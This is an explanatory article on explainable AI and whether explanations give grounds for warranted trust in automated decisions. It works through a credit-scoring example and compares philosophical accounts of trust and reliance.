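# Explainable AI and Warranted Trust in Automated Decisions

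## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and who is asked to trust it?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why a system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules for a task from past examples. Banks use such programs to estimate whether borrowers will repay. Hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use them to help with diagnoses, hiring and benefits. The people affected usually cannot see how the program arrived at its result, and organisations often respond to that worry by promising explanations that will let people trust the decisions. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have examined whether explanations can give people good grounds for trust or merely increase it.

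A refused loan is a common example in this field. A bank's program, the model, takes in facts about a homeowner applying for a loan (the features, or inputs) and produces a score for the risk that she will not repay. A loan officer sees the score, and the bank refuses her. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit from IBM, gives a realistic example. It uses 10,459 anonymised American applications for credit secured on a home to predict whether an applicant will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. A small neural network in the tutorial classes applicant number 1272 as a bad risk. None of her accounts had ever been in arrears, but her credit-risk score was 65, below the average of 72 (higher is better), and she owed 57 percent of the limit on her credit cards and similar accounts.

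### Who trusts, and what they trust

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom. In a loan decision, one of their examples, customer-facing staff enter the data and pass on the result, while more senior staff set the policy that turns a score into a decision. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the bank decides about. The model learned from the records of earlier borrowers, often without their knowledge, and regulators may inspect the whole arrangement. These people want different things. The applicant wants to know how to improve the score or challenge it, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it.

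People with a stake in a loan-scoring model also trust different things. The loan officer has to decide whether to believe the model's score for one applicant, and over months he forms a view of the model as a whole. The applicant may never learn that the model exists. She deals with the officer and the bank, and if she trusts anything, it may be the officer's willingness to overrule an unreasonable score or the bank's care in choosing its tools. A regulator has to judge both the model and the bank that runs it. People who will never apply for the loan still have an interest in whether banks that lend this way treat people decently.

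A person can trust one of these objects without trusting the others. An officer can trust the model but doubt today's score because he knows that the income on the form is wrong. An applicant can accept that the model predicts well on average but believe that the bank has set the approval cutoff in the wrong place. The bank chooses that cutoff, and an explanation of the score does not explain the choice.

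### Why the model is opaque

Opacity also depends on the person. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) adopted a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The same scoring system can be clear enough to the engineer but opaque to the teller who types in the application.

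Complexity is the most familiar cause. The network that classed applicant 1272 has only 262 adjustable numbers, which the bank could print on a page. Reading them would not help anyone understand the decision, because each of the network's ten intermediate units mixes all 23 features and the output then mixes the ten units. Lenders' models can be far larger. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model whose design calls for 1,650 decision trees and a neural network, with a second network to combine their results.

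A learned model's rules also have no author. Zednik points out that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but not the values that the model's parameters end up with. A bank officer puzzled by a clause in a written lending policy can in principle ask its author what the clause is for, but cannot do this with a learned model.

The third cause of opacity is secrecy. Companies own their models and have commercial reasons to keep them private, besides the worry that people will game them. Even a two-line rule is opaque to an applicant if the bank keeps it secret, and only disclosure can fix that.

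Banks accept complex models because they are supposed to be more accurate, and Pratama and Tseng write that the margin over simple models is large enough that institutions will not give it up. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial compares three models on applications held back for testing. A two-clause rule was right 69.7 percent of the time, the neural network 72.2 percent, and a readable model that adds up 36 weighted terms 72.6 percent. The neural network was therefore no more accurate than the 36-term model, although one small network on one dataset is limited evidence.

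### Five explanations of one refusal

Suppose the applicant asks why. What she hears will depend on the kind of explanation the bank has chosen.

An interpretable model is simple enough to be its own explanation. The two-clause rule in the tutorial refuses applicants with 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts if their risk score is 75 or less, and applicants with more than 17 if their score is 72 or less. Applicant 1272, with a score of 65 and 17 accounts, is refused under the first clause. That clause fully explains the refusal, provided that the bank actually decides by this rule. If the bank uses the neural network instead, the rule is a different model, and the two can give different decisions. For example, the rule accepts a past applicant with a score of 73 and 19 accounts, but the network refuses her.

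A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The most popular method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages how much a feature changes the output across all possible combinations of the other features. Another method, LIME, slightly alters an applicant's data many times and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. Lenders commonly use both, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), partly because American law requires them to give reasons for certain credit decisions. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an invented example of a refusal, in which a credit score of 580 gets −0.35, an income of $28,000 gets −0.25, debts of $10,000 get −0.15, and length of employment gets +0.10. SHAP values add up to the difference between the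 applicant's output and the model's average output, so these four factors together put this applicant 0.65 below the average. The values rank the factors but don't show how much more income the applicant would have needed to be approved.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For applicant 1272, the tutorial's method finds that the network would have approved her with the combination of a risk score of about 81, an average account age of about 66 months and just over 21 satisfactory accounts. This comes closer to what she wants to know, but it has two limitations. The risk score is itself a composite of other risk markers, so she learns that it was too low but not why. The method also only increases feature values, so it cannot suggest paying down her cards, which she could perhaps start doing this month.

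The bank could also point to similar past cases. The tutorial picks five earlier applicants whom the network also classifies as bad risks and weights them by how well they represent this applicant. The first gets 78 percent of the weight.

| | Applicant 1272 | Counterfactual approval | Most similar past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 65 | 81 | 73 |
| Average account age (months) | 52 | 66 | 53 |
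| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 21.4 | 19 |
| Card and similar debt (% of limit) | 57 | 57 | 31 |

The method deliberately picks cases that resemble the applicant in different ways, and some resemblances are hard to see. One of the five cases had 66 credit inquiries in six months, while she had five. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), who introduced the toolkit in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, recommend this kind of explanation for the loan officer, who wants to check a recommendation against similar ones. It may be nearly useless to the applicant. According to *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019), "your score was similar to that of someone else we refused" might help an engineer but offers a refused person almost nothing.

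The newest option is a rationale written by a large language model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out that an applicant cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means. They give a language model the three largest attributions, the applicant's details and the typical values among approved applicants, and it writes a letter. One letter, based on German loan records from the 1970s, puts the applicant's risk at 70 percent. It gives the length of the loan as the main reason, 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants, and adds that her credit history counted in her favour. The researchers set the threshold for refusal at a risk of 25 percent to get enough refusals to study. A bank would set its own threshold, and the letter would not help anyone judge whether that threshold was a good one.

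Prose like this is easy to read, but it is two steps removed from the model. Pratama and Tseng audited a rationale from a small language model and found that it had reversed three of the four factors it was given, presenting them as risks when the attributions counted them in the applicant's favour. That is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. The choice of language model matters a good deal. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared five and found that a more faithful one removed the gaps in accuracy between social groups that they had found in the letters. A language model can also be asked to work out the important factors itself, without the attributions, but then the text is not based on anything computed from the bank's model. People also make mistakes when they put explanations into prose. The tutorial's plain-English summary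 of the counterfactual misreports the average age of the applicant's credit accounts as the length of time her loan application had been on file.

### One output or the whole model

Most of these explanations are local, meaning that they explain a single decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants. The two-clause rule is both, which is a large part of its appeal. With an opaque model, the bank has to produce the two separately, for different people. Arya and colleagues give the refused applicant a local explanation and give a global one to a bank executive who wants to know whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. The global explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one. A surrogate can imitate the model well overall and still be wrong about an individual applicant.

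Averaging many local explanations is another way to get a global picture, but it loses information too. Pratama and Tseng computed attributions for 100 applications and averaged their sizes to rank the features. Such a ranking omits the direction of each feature's effect. For income, the attributions pointed one way in about 53 percent of cases and the other way in the rest, partly as one would expect when some applicants earn a lot and others little. It may therefore be true that income matters to the model, but an applicant cannot tell from this whether her income helped or hurt. Inferring the model's general behavior from one local explanation is no safer. A regulator who read applicant 1272's counterfactual would learn nothing about how the network treats older borrowers or people with short credit histories.

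### The claim that explanations create trust

The idea that explanation leads to trust appears throughout the field. Arya and colleagues call insight into a system's decision-making "a key component in fostering trust and confidence in AI systems". The best historical statement of the idea comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning (2016) presented the plan to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He wrote that explanations would be essential if users were to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the next generation of systems. One of his diagrams shows a user of existing AI asking "When can I trust you?" and a user of the systems the programme was meant to produce saying "I know when to trust you".

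DARPA had in mind users like an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue, or an operator deciding when to send out an autonomous vehicle. The loan officer is in much the same position. The applicant's position is different because she receives a refusal rather than a recommendation she can accept or decline.

"Knowing when to trust" includes knowing when not to, so the programme's evaluation plan listed appropriate trust among the things to measure. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress article by Gunning and Aha, repeats the aim of appropriate trust but also says that the teams were assessing how well explanations "improve user understanding, user trust, and user task performance". Improving someone's trust could mean making it more discerning or simply increasing it. The ambiguity persists in *A Comprehensive Perspective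 on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), which warns that a lack of transparency undermines trust and defines trustworthiness as "the ability of the system to be trusted by the user". On that definition, a system becomes more trustworthy whenever people become more willing to trust it, whether or not it does its job any better.

The two readings can conflict. The network in the loan example is right about 72 times in 100. Suppose an officer follows it every time, until explanations lead him to overrule ten of the 28 mistaken scores and none of the correct ones. He now follows the network less often and gets 82 cases right. He trusts it less, but his trust is better founded, or closer to what philosophers call warranted trust, which depends on whether the system deserves it. If explanations instead led him to stop making those ten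 corrections, his trust would rise and ten more people would get the wrong decision.

The AI Explainability 360 tutorial contains a small, apparently unintended example of this. A bank employee looks at five past cases, sees that applicant 1272 resembles other people whose loans were rejected, concludes that she poses a similar risk, and rejects her too. But the label "bad" on those five cases is the network's own prediction, not a record of whether any of the five fell behind on their payments. The employee has learned only that the network treats similar people alike, which it would also do if it were wrong about all of them.

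## Is trusting a system different from relying on it?

A loan officer who decides applications according to a network's scores relies on the network. Whether he also trusts it depends on what trust is, and philosophers disagree far more about trust than about reliance. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg defines relying on something to do a thing as acting on the supposition that it will do it, and this definition is widely used. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives everyday examples. People rely on a ticket seller to process their ticket, on a microwave door to open after two minutes, and on the tide to peak at half past eight so that they can go sailing.

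Reliance in this sense requires very little. Sailors rely on the tide even though it is not aware of them. They don't have to believe it will come on time, only plan as if it will, as Richard Holton pointed out in 1994. A loan officer who doubts the network's score but refuses the loan because he has no time to look into it has relied on the network. He may even rely on it without knowing, if the office software sorts the applications by score before he sees them.

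Trust seems to require more than reliance. Most philosophers think of it as reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, and disagree about what that factor is. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, denies that trust is a kind of reliance at all, but the debate over whether anyone can trust a machine has mostly been about the extra factor.

### What turns reliance into trust

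On the most influential account, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They then rely on their fellow shoppers' fear, whereas before they trusted in their good will. This difference affects how people may react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them.

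Baier also holds that trust involves discretion. When we trust someone, we let them look after something we care about and leave some of the judgement to them, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded those limits, even if she meant well. Discretion is useful because nobody can write instructions for everything, but it also lets people disguise ill will as an honest mistake. An officer who turned an applicant down out of dislike could tell her that the score left him no choice.

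According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, critics of the good-will account of trust object that people often trust strangers without presuming any good will. Holton argued that a person can also rely on someone's good will without trusting them. A confidence trickster, for example, relies on his victim's good will to get her money but doesn't trust her. Zac Cogley replied that trust includes the belief that the other person *owes* one good will, which the trickster doesn't believe of his victim. This answers Holton's counterexample, but it makes trust depend less on how the other person feels and more on what they owe.

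Holton places the extra factor in the person who trusts. He called it the participant stance, the attitude people take toward those they deal with as persons rather than as things to predict or manage. To trust someone is to rely on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they come through. The trickster isn't ready to feel either toward his victim, and if she keeps her money, he has only miscalculated.

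Hawley defined trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch by mistake, leaving Hawley to eat the leftovers. She relies on the colleague but doesn't trust them, since they never committed to feeding her. If the two have talked about tomorrow's lunch and how much they look forward to it, she can fairly expect an apology if there is no lunch. Hawley defined distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Neither trust nor distrust applies where there is no commitment, so a shelf that drops a vase has not betrayed anyone.

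Russell Hardin proposed a more calculating factor, encapsulated interest. I trust you if I think that you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his daydreams. He meets Hardin's condition, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. When a bank refuses a loan, the condition may not be met at all. A bank that wants a customer's business for the next thirty years has a reason to treat her well, but a bank whose network has classed her as a bad risk may not want her business.

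### The argument that nobody can trust an AI system

Machines seem to lack most of these extra factors. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) therefore argued that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan was replying to a group of experts advising the European Commission, who had proposed that people should build a relationship of trust with AI. Joshua Hatherley reached the same conclusion about doctors and patients in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020).

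1. A person can trust something only if it can have motives toward her, such as good will, or obligations to her.
2. AI systems have neither motives nor obligations.
3. Therefore nobody can trust an AI system. People can only rely on it.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out a similar version of the argument to answer it. They stress that it does not conclude that AI is untrustworthy. If the argument works, calling the bank's network untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy, like giving a colour to a number. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for this reason.

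The premise about AI is hard to deny for a credit-scoring network with 262 adjustable numbers. Zanotti and colleagues accept it for AI systems in general, and regard machines with consciousness and free will as conjecture. They mention one attempt to avoid the premise by defining intentions loosely enough that some artificial systems have them. It is harder to deny that a system has motives if it plans and pursues goals, but having a goal does not amount to having good will toward the applicant, let alone an obligation to her. The premise describes only existing machines, so it does not rule out other machines that have good will or obligations. The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but trust only agents, and she expressly allowed that the agents might be artificial.

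A network makes no promises, but its vendor and the bank can make promises about it, and some computer scientists define trust in AI in terms of such contracts. On Hawley's terms, these promises still don't make the network itself something one can trust. If the vendor had guaranteed a certain accuracy and an officer found that the test results were invented, the officer could properly feel betrayed by the vendor.

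The argument depends more on the premise about trust, which is also easier to attack. Ferrario points out that at work people often trust each other's competence with little regard to feelings or morals. Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter, since people say that they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist. The philosopher Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that the other party will do the job, from affective trust, which adds the expectation that they ought to. Only affective trust can end in betrayal, but Faulkner counts both as genuine trust. If he is right, the premise is false, because people can have predictive trust in a network.

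Ryan's *In AI We Trust* grants that AI meets every requirement of what Ryan calls the rational account, on which trust is much like Faulkner's predictive kind, but holds that this account describes reliance and wrongly calls it trust. The two sides are then arguing about how to define trust. Examples can't easily resolve that argument because, as Zanotti and colleagues observe, philosophers don't agree on which relationships count as trust, so they have no settled cases to test a definition against.

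The argument establishes that one kind of trust, in which the trusting person can properly feel betrayed, doesn't fit a loan-scoring network. It takes a further argument to show that no other attitude toward the network counts as trust.

### Trust without motives

Several philosophers have described such an attitude. C. Thi Nguyen takes trust to be an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts her rope, for example, has stopped asking whether it will hold. Nguyen thinks she can even feel betrayed by the rope if it fails, because she had made it part of how she acts. If that reaction is fair, a thing can betray us without having a will, and Ryan's argument loses its best support. Even if the climber is only shocked, as many readers will feel, the attitude is real, and officers who have used the same software for years surely have it.

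Mariarosaria Taddeo, writing about trust in digital settings, described it as a property of a relationship rather than a relationship in its own right. One party hands a task to another, and trust means not spending effort on supervision. Trust between people is partly like this too. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone trusts a driver to go straight home after work but then secretly follows the car the whole way, and the trust seems to disappear. Not every precaution has this effect, since parents who insure the car before lending it to their teenager can still trust the teenager. Likewise, a bank can trust its model and still set money aside for defaults, but it apparently doesn't trust the model if it has staff redo every score by hand.

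Philip Nickel keeps more of what Baier had in mind, dropping good will but retaining discretion. He holds that to trust a medical AI system is to give it discretionary authority, which means letting it settle a question such as a diagnosis. On this account, a bank that lets the network's answer stand as the decision trusts the network, but a bank that uses identical software and has an officer weigh the score alongside the payslips does not. Ramón Alvarado is more restrictive and argues that the only legitimate trust to give AI is epistemic trust, the kind people give to a source of knowledge. An officer could then legitimately trust the network about the risk of default, but not to treat applicants decently.

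Other philosophers accept that AI cannot be trustworthy in the moral sense and argue that nobody needs it to be. Even if engineers could give the bank's network a conscience, the officer would be no better at spotting its mistakes, because a conscience contains no information about who repays loans. He needs an indication of how reliable each score is, ideally with an explanation, because he should treat a score that is 80 percent reliable differently from one that is 20 percent reliable. On this view, moral character matters most when there is no track record. A manager may let an honest beginner assess her first applications because honest people are usually careful, but a model that the bank has tested on thousands of past loans already has a track record. These philosophers would use "trustworthy" only where it means more than "reliable".

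This is a good answer for the officer if the reliability figures are accurate. It is less useful to the applicant, who never sees the figures and whose complaint may not be about accuracy. She may object to the bank's cutoff, or to the model's use of facts about her that she thinks should not be used.

Zanotti and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. In the European expert group's guidelines, accuracy comes under only one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, alongside others such as human oversight, privacy and fairness. They want to keep the word "trust" because it covers these ethical matters, but as a separate notion from trust between people. Both notions require the trusted party to be more than reliable, and in both the person trusting is vulnerable to some risk. One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer well in tests but does worse on dark skin.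 A defender of plain reliability could reply that this is a failure of reliability, which the developers would have found if they had measured accuracy separately for each group. Oversight and respect for people's autonomy are harder to treat as matters of reliability. But it isn't obvious that calling them parts of *trust* helps, since a regulator could require them by name.

### Trust as a measure of reliance

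Ferrario proposes treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree, instead of looking for an extra factor that separates the two. The proposal starts from three expectations people have when they rely on AI. The reliance should be appropriate, meaning that they follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. It should be efficient, without wasted time or effort. It should also be calibrated, which here means that the system's actual capabilities cause people to rely on it.

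In one example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. He and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob keeps going back to the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors on their rounds to ask for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface so that he can study how the system works. He tells his colleagues that you can never be too sure. They all rely on the system equally appropriately, but Bob puts in much more effort. Ferrario considers this a difference in trust.

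The level of trust falls as monitoring rises, an idea that comes from Taddeo. It rises with the stakes, which Michele Loi, Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò defined in 2023 as the gain that the relying person expects after allowing for possible losses. The expected gain depends on how confident that person is. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on a loan if its officer follows a correct score and loses $5,000 if he follows a wrong one. If he is 90 percent confident in the score, the expected gain is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000, or $400. If his confidence rises to 95 percent, the expected gain is $700, so he trusts the network more if he checks it the same amount.

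Confidence matters because monitoring is not always a choice. Bob's hospital requires him to carry out a series of checks whatever he thinks of the system, but his trust can still grow as he learns more about it. Checking a system now can also justify checking it less later. Bob's special interface lowers his trust while he is studying the system and may raise it afterwards, once he has a good idea of how accurate the system is. An explanation could work the same way.

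The proposal is useful because it applies to both people and machines, doesn't require anyone to decide whether a network has motives, and relies on something researchers can observe, which is how much people check. Ferrario concedes that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically and that some philosophers will always want trust to mean more. Inferring trust from monitoring can also mislead. An officer with three minutes per application hardly checks anything, but he may be short of time rather than trusting. The confidence term is supposed to separate the two cases, so a researcher who counts checks without asking about confidence would mistake a rushed officer for a trusting one.

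### The officer, the applicant and the choice of word

The accounts give different answers about the two people in the loan example.

| Account | The officer and the network | The applicant and the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Baier: good will | He only relies on it. | She trusts the bank if she counts on its staff to care what happens to her. |
| Holton: participant stance | He only relies on it, unless a wrong score would make him feel betrayed. | She trusts the bank if a careless refusal would make her feel betrayed. |
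| Hawley: commitment | He neither trusts nor distrusts it. | She trusts the bank if she thinks it has committed itself to a fair assessment and counts on getting one. |
| Hardin: encapsulated interest | He only relies on it. | She trusts the bank if she thinks it wants to keep her as a customer. |
| Nguyen: unquestioning attitude | He trusts it once he stops questioning its scores. | She trusts the bank if she applies without wondering how it decides. |
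| Nickel: discretionary authority | He trusts it if he lets its answer stand. | The account concerns trust in AI, and she has no authority to give the network. |
| Ferrario: efficient reliance | He trusts it to some degree, and more as he checks less or becomes more confident. | The same holds for her reliance on the bank. |

For the officer, much of the disagreement is about which word to use. Whether he calls his attitude trust or reliance, he should want it to depend on how often the network is right and on whether he can tell when it is wrong.

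The applicant's case is different because she has little control. She relies on the bank when she hands over her payslips and puts off the roof repairs until she hears back. She can't check the network's work, and she may have nowhere else to apply. If trust were simply reliance without checking, she would count as very trusting. But she is more like the customers who keep buying food from the shop after the poisoning because they have to eat. So how much people check is little evidence of their trust unless they are free to check.

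Her column also assumes that a person can trust a bank. Baier and Jones both counted firms among the things people can trust. Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to them. Bennett (2023) answers her in *Trusting groups* by extending the commitment account to groups. The extension seems natural for a bank, which signs contracts, publishes policies, and can apologise and pay compensation when it breaks them.

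Ryan's *In AI We Trust* warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it, and also encourages them to treat it as human. An applicant who hears that "the system" refused her may direct her anger at the software, which cannot be held responsible. If the bank has told its customers that they can trust its AI, then on Hawley's account the bank itself has made a commitment. If the network wrongly refuses a customer, the bank has let her down and owes her an apology.

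## What makes trust warranted, and how could an explanation help?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition of warranted trust on whether the trust depends on how well the system works. Suppose two loan officers follow a network's scores, one because they are usually right and the other because they appear on a handsome screen. The officers make the same decisions today, but if the network gets worse, the first has a reason to stop following it, while the second will carry on.

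### From vulnerability to warranted trust

The definition starts with vulnerability. A person can trust a model only if something could go wrong for her, she would mind if it did, and she is aware of both. The officer meets this condition because a wrong score may lead him to lend to someone who defaults. The applicant risks losing a loan she deserves or paying too much interest, though Jacovi and colleagues count her as trusting the model only if she has a choice about using it. People who already know the answer are not vulnerable, so asking them whether they trust the model does not measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven sets of language tasks used to study explanations and found only two or three in which the work was laborious enough, and a mistake serious enough, for trust to matter.

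The next ingredient is a contract, by which they mean a particular thing the model should do. The idea comes from Hawley's account of trust as a response to commitments, and they insist that the contract be explicit. "Do you trust the model?" has no clear answer, but an officer can say whether he trusts it to predict who will fall behind on payments, or not to discriminate by race. A model can fulfill one contract but not another, or fulfill the same contract in some settings but not others. Robert Hoffman, who studies how people work with machines, was sure his word processor would handle simple documents and just as sure it would crash on long ones.

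A model is *trustworthy* to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trustworthiness is a fact about the model, whereas trust is a person's attitude toward it. A person trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. She distrusts it if she believes it can't and refuses the risk for that reason. Someone who has never heard of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

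Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the model can do would change the trust. Suppose vendors with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces. Interface quality and accuracy would then be correlated, but an officer who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if the vendor put a worse model behind the same screens. His trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, although it won't harm him while the model stays excellent. Distrust can also be warranted, and Jacovi and colleagues think warranted distrust is what makes an imperfect model usable.

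They apply this account of trust only to systems that people credit with intentions, and call dependence on other systems reliance. Presumably few officers think a risk score has intentions. The distinction matters little here, because we can ask what causes a person's reliance just as we can ask what causes their trust.

### Warranted, justified and calibrated trust

Trust is *justified* if the person has good reasons for it, whatever caused it, and *calibrated* if its level matches the level of trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as roughly synonymous with "warranted". Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that calibrated trust need not be warranted, but they interpret calibrated trust as a form of justified trust, in which every level of trust suits the level of trustworthiness. Warranted, justified and calibrated trust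 are worth distinguishing because a person can have any one without the other two.

Trust that is only warranted is the oddest of the three. In Ferrario and Loi's example, a physician stops checking an AI system's outputs because a new feature shows him summary statistics about its training data. The data helps make the system accurate, so his trust is connected to its trustworthiness. If the statistics had shown a tiny or lopsided dataset, he would presumably have kept checking. But the statistics are a poor reason to stop checking altogether, and he now trusts the system too much.

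Trust can be justified without being warranted. Suppose a respected auditor reports that the bank's model is right 90 percent of the time, but the auditor tested the wrong version by mistake, and the version the officer uses is right 60 percent of the time. The officer has a good reason for his trust, but it is too high, and it would be the same however accurate his version was. If his version also happened to be right 90 percent of the time, his trust would be justified and calibrated but still unwarranted. Ferrario and Loi compare such trust to Gettier cases, in which a belief is justified but true only by luck, and consider it of little practical interest. Banks may not be able to ignore it, since an officer who relies on last year's audit after a software update is in a similar position.

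Trust can be calibrated by accident. An officer might trust a vendor's models more the nicer their screens look. If the vendor spends more on the screens of its more accurate models, his trust will match their accuracy. But it is based only on appearance, so he would keep trusting a model that became less accurate if its screens stayed the same.

Ferrario and Loi also point out that a causal connection does not justify any particular level of trust. If a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent and an officer's confidence in it falls from 99 to 95 percent, the model's trustworthiness has some effect on his trust, but he is still far too confident. Their ideal is trust that is both justified and warranted. Good reasons alone don't guarantee the right level of trust, so an officer deciding how many scores to double-check also needs his trust to be calibrated.

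### Two routes to warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can earn warranted trust. They call trust *intrinsic* if it comes from understanding how the model really reasons and finding that this matches one's own idea of how a good decision is made. They compare this to trusting a doctor who backs up her claims with respectable studies. An officer can have intrinsic trust in a two-clause lending rule if she reads it and agrees that few satisfactory accounts and a low credit score are sensible grounds for refusal.

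An unfaithful explanation cannot produce intrinsic trust, because the user would be approving of reasoning that the model did not use. An accurate and simple explanation can also fail, because a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task without knowing whether the branches make sense. Explanations can also leave out the one thing the user wants to know. An officer who thinks an applicant's postcode should play no part in the decision needs to know whether it does, and may not need to know much else.

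Checking a model's reasoning against the user's expectations is unreliable when those expectations are wrong. A loan officer who wrongly believes that self-employed people are bad borrowers will be reassured by a model that marks them down. His approval is evidence that the model is trustworthy only if the reasoning he approves of tends to give right answers.

*Extrinsic* trust comes from how the model performs, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the model's record in use, or its results on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. All of these depend on the quality of the evaluation. The test cases must resemble the applicants the officer will meet, the recorded answers must be correct, and lending conditions must not have changed much since. The measure must also fit the contract. A single accuracy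 figure does not measure racial discrimination, and a tester can look for it only by comparing groups. Even that comparison can use several formal measures of fairness, and no model can satisfy all of them. Some philosophers think a good enough record makes explanations unnecessary, but for Jacovi and colleagues either route can lead to warranted trust.

### A test for warranted trust

Asking officers how much they trust a model cannot reveal whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment:

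1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy the model really is, for example by damaging it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

If a model is made less accurate without its users' knowledge, the size of the drop in their trust indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Suppose a bank has two groups of officers work through old applications with a model that is right 90% of the time. After each decision, one group learns whether the borrower repaid, while the other sees only a polished dashboard. Both groups rate their trust at 8 out of 10. The bank then secretly lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, and the officers work through another batch. The group that learns the outcomes now rates its trust at 5, while the dashboard group still rates it at 8. The outcome group's trust was at least partly warranted, and the dashboard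 group's apparently was not.

A real experiment would need a control group that keeps the undamaged model, since ratings can drift from boredom alone. If that group's rating fell by half a point, the damage would explain only 2.5 points of the 3-point drop. The test also cannot show whether 5 is the appropriate rating for a model that is correct 60 percent of the time.

If a person's trust does not change when the model does, it may still be warranted. Suppose an officer trusts the model because of a careful audit, and the bank secretly damages the model the next day. He will not change his mind, but the definition requires only that some possible change in the model would change his trust, and a worse model would have done worse in the audit. To test his trust fairly, the bank would have to repeat the audit on the damaged model and give him the results.

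Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) found in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* that accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and that people's ratings of their own trust did not match their behaviour. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a loan-approval experiment with a good and a bad AI. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most, while experts' trust was calibrated to both systems.

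### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues also use a credit model to show how an explanation could help someone use a model that is no better than a coin toss. In a version with invented numbers, a model approves or refuses 1,000 applicants, half salaried and half self-employed. It is right about 450 of the 500 salaried applicants but only 50 of the 500 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore 50 percent, and an officer who knows only this figure has no reason to use the model.

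Suppose an explanation reveals the pattern. The model has only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong one gives the right one. The officer can then follow the model for salaried applicants and reverse it for self-employed ones, getting 450 + 450 = 900 decisions right, or 90 percent. If he is uneasy about reversing answers, he can judge the self-employed applicants himself. If he is right about 70 percent of them, he would get 450 + 350 = 800 decisions right.

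Jacovi and colleagues conclude that to trust a model to be correct, a user needs access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Such trust is not really trust in the model's average performance.

Many explanations would not provide this. A feature attribution for one applicant might show that being self-employed lowered her score, but not whether that was a mistake. Somebody has to compare the model's answers with what borrowers actually did, group by group, to discover that it is wrong about 450 of the 500. A table of test results would show this without explaining the model's reasoning.

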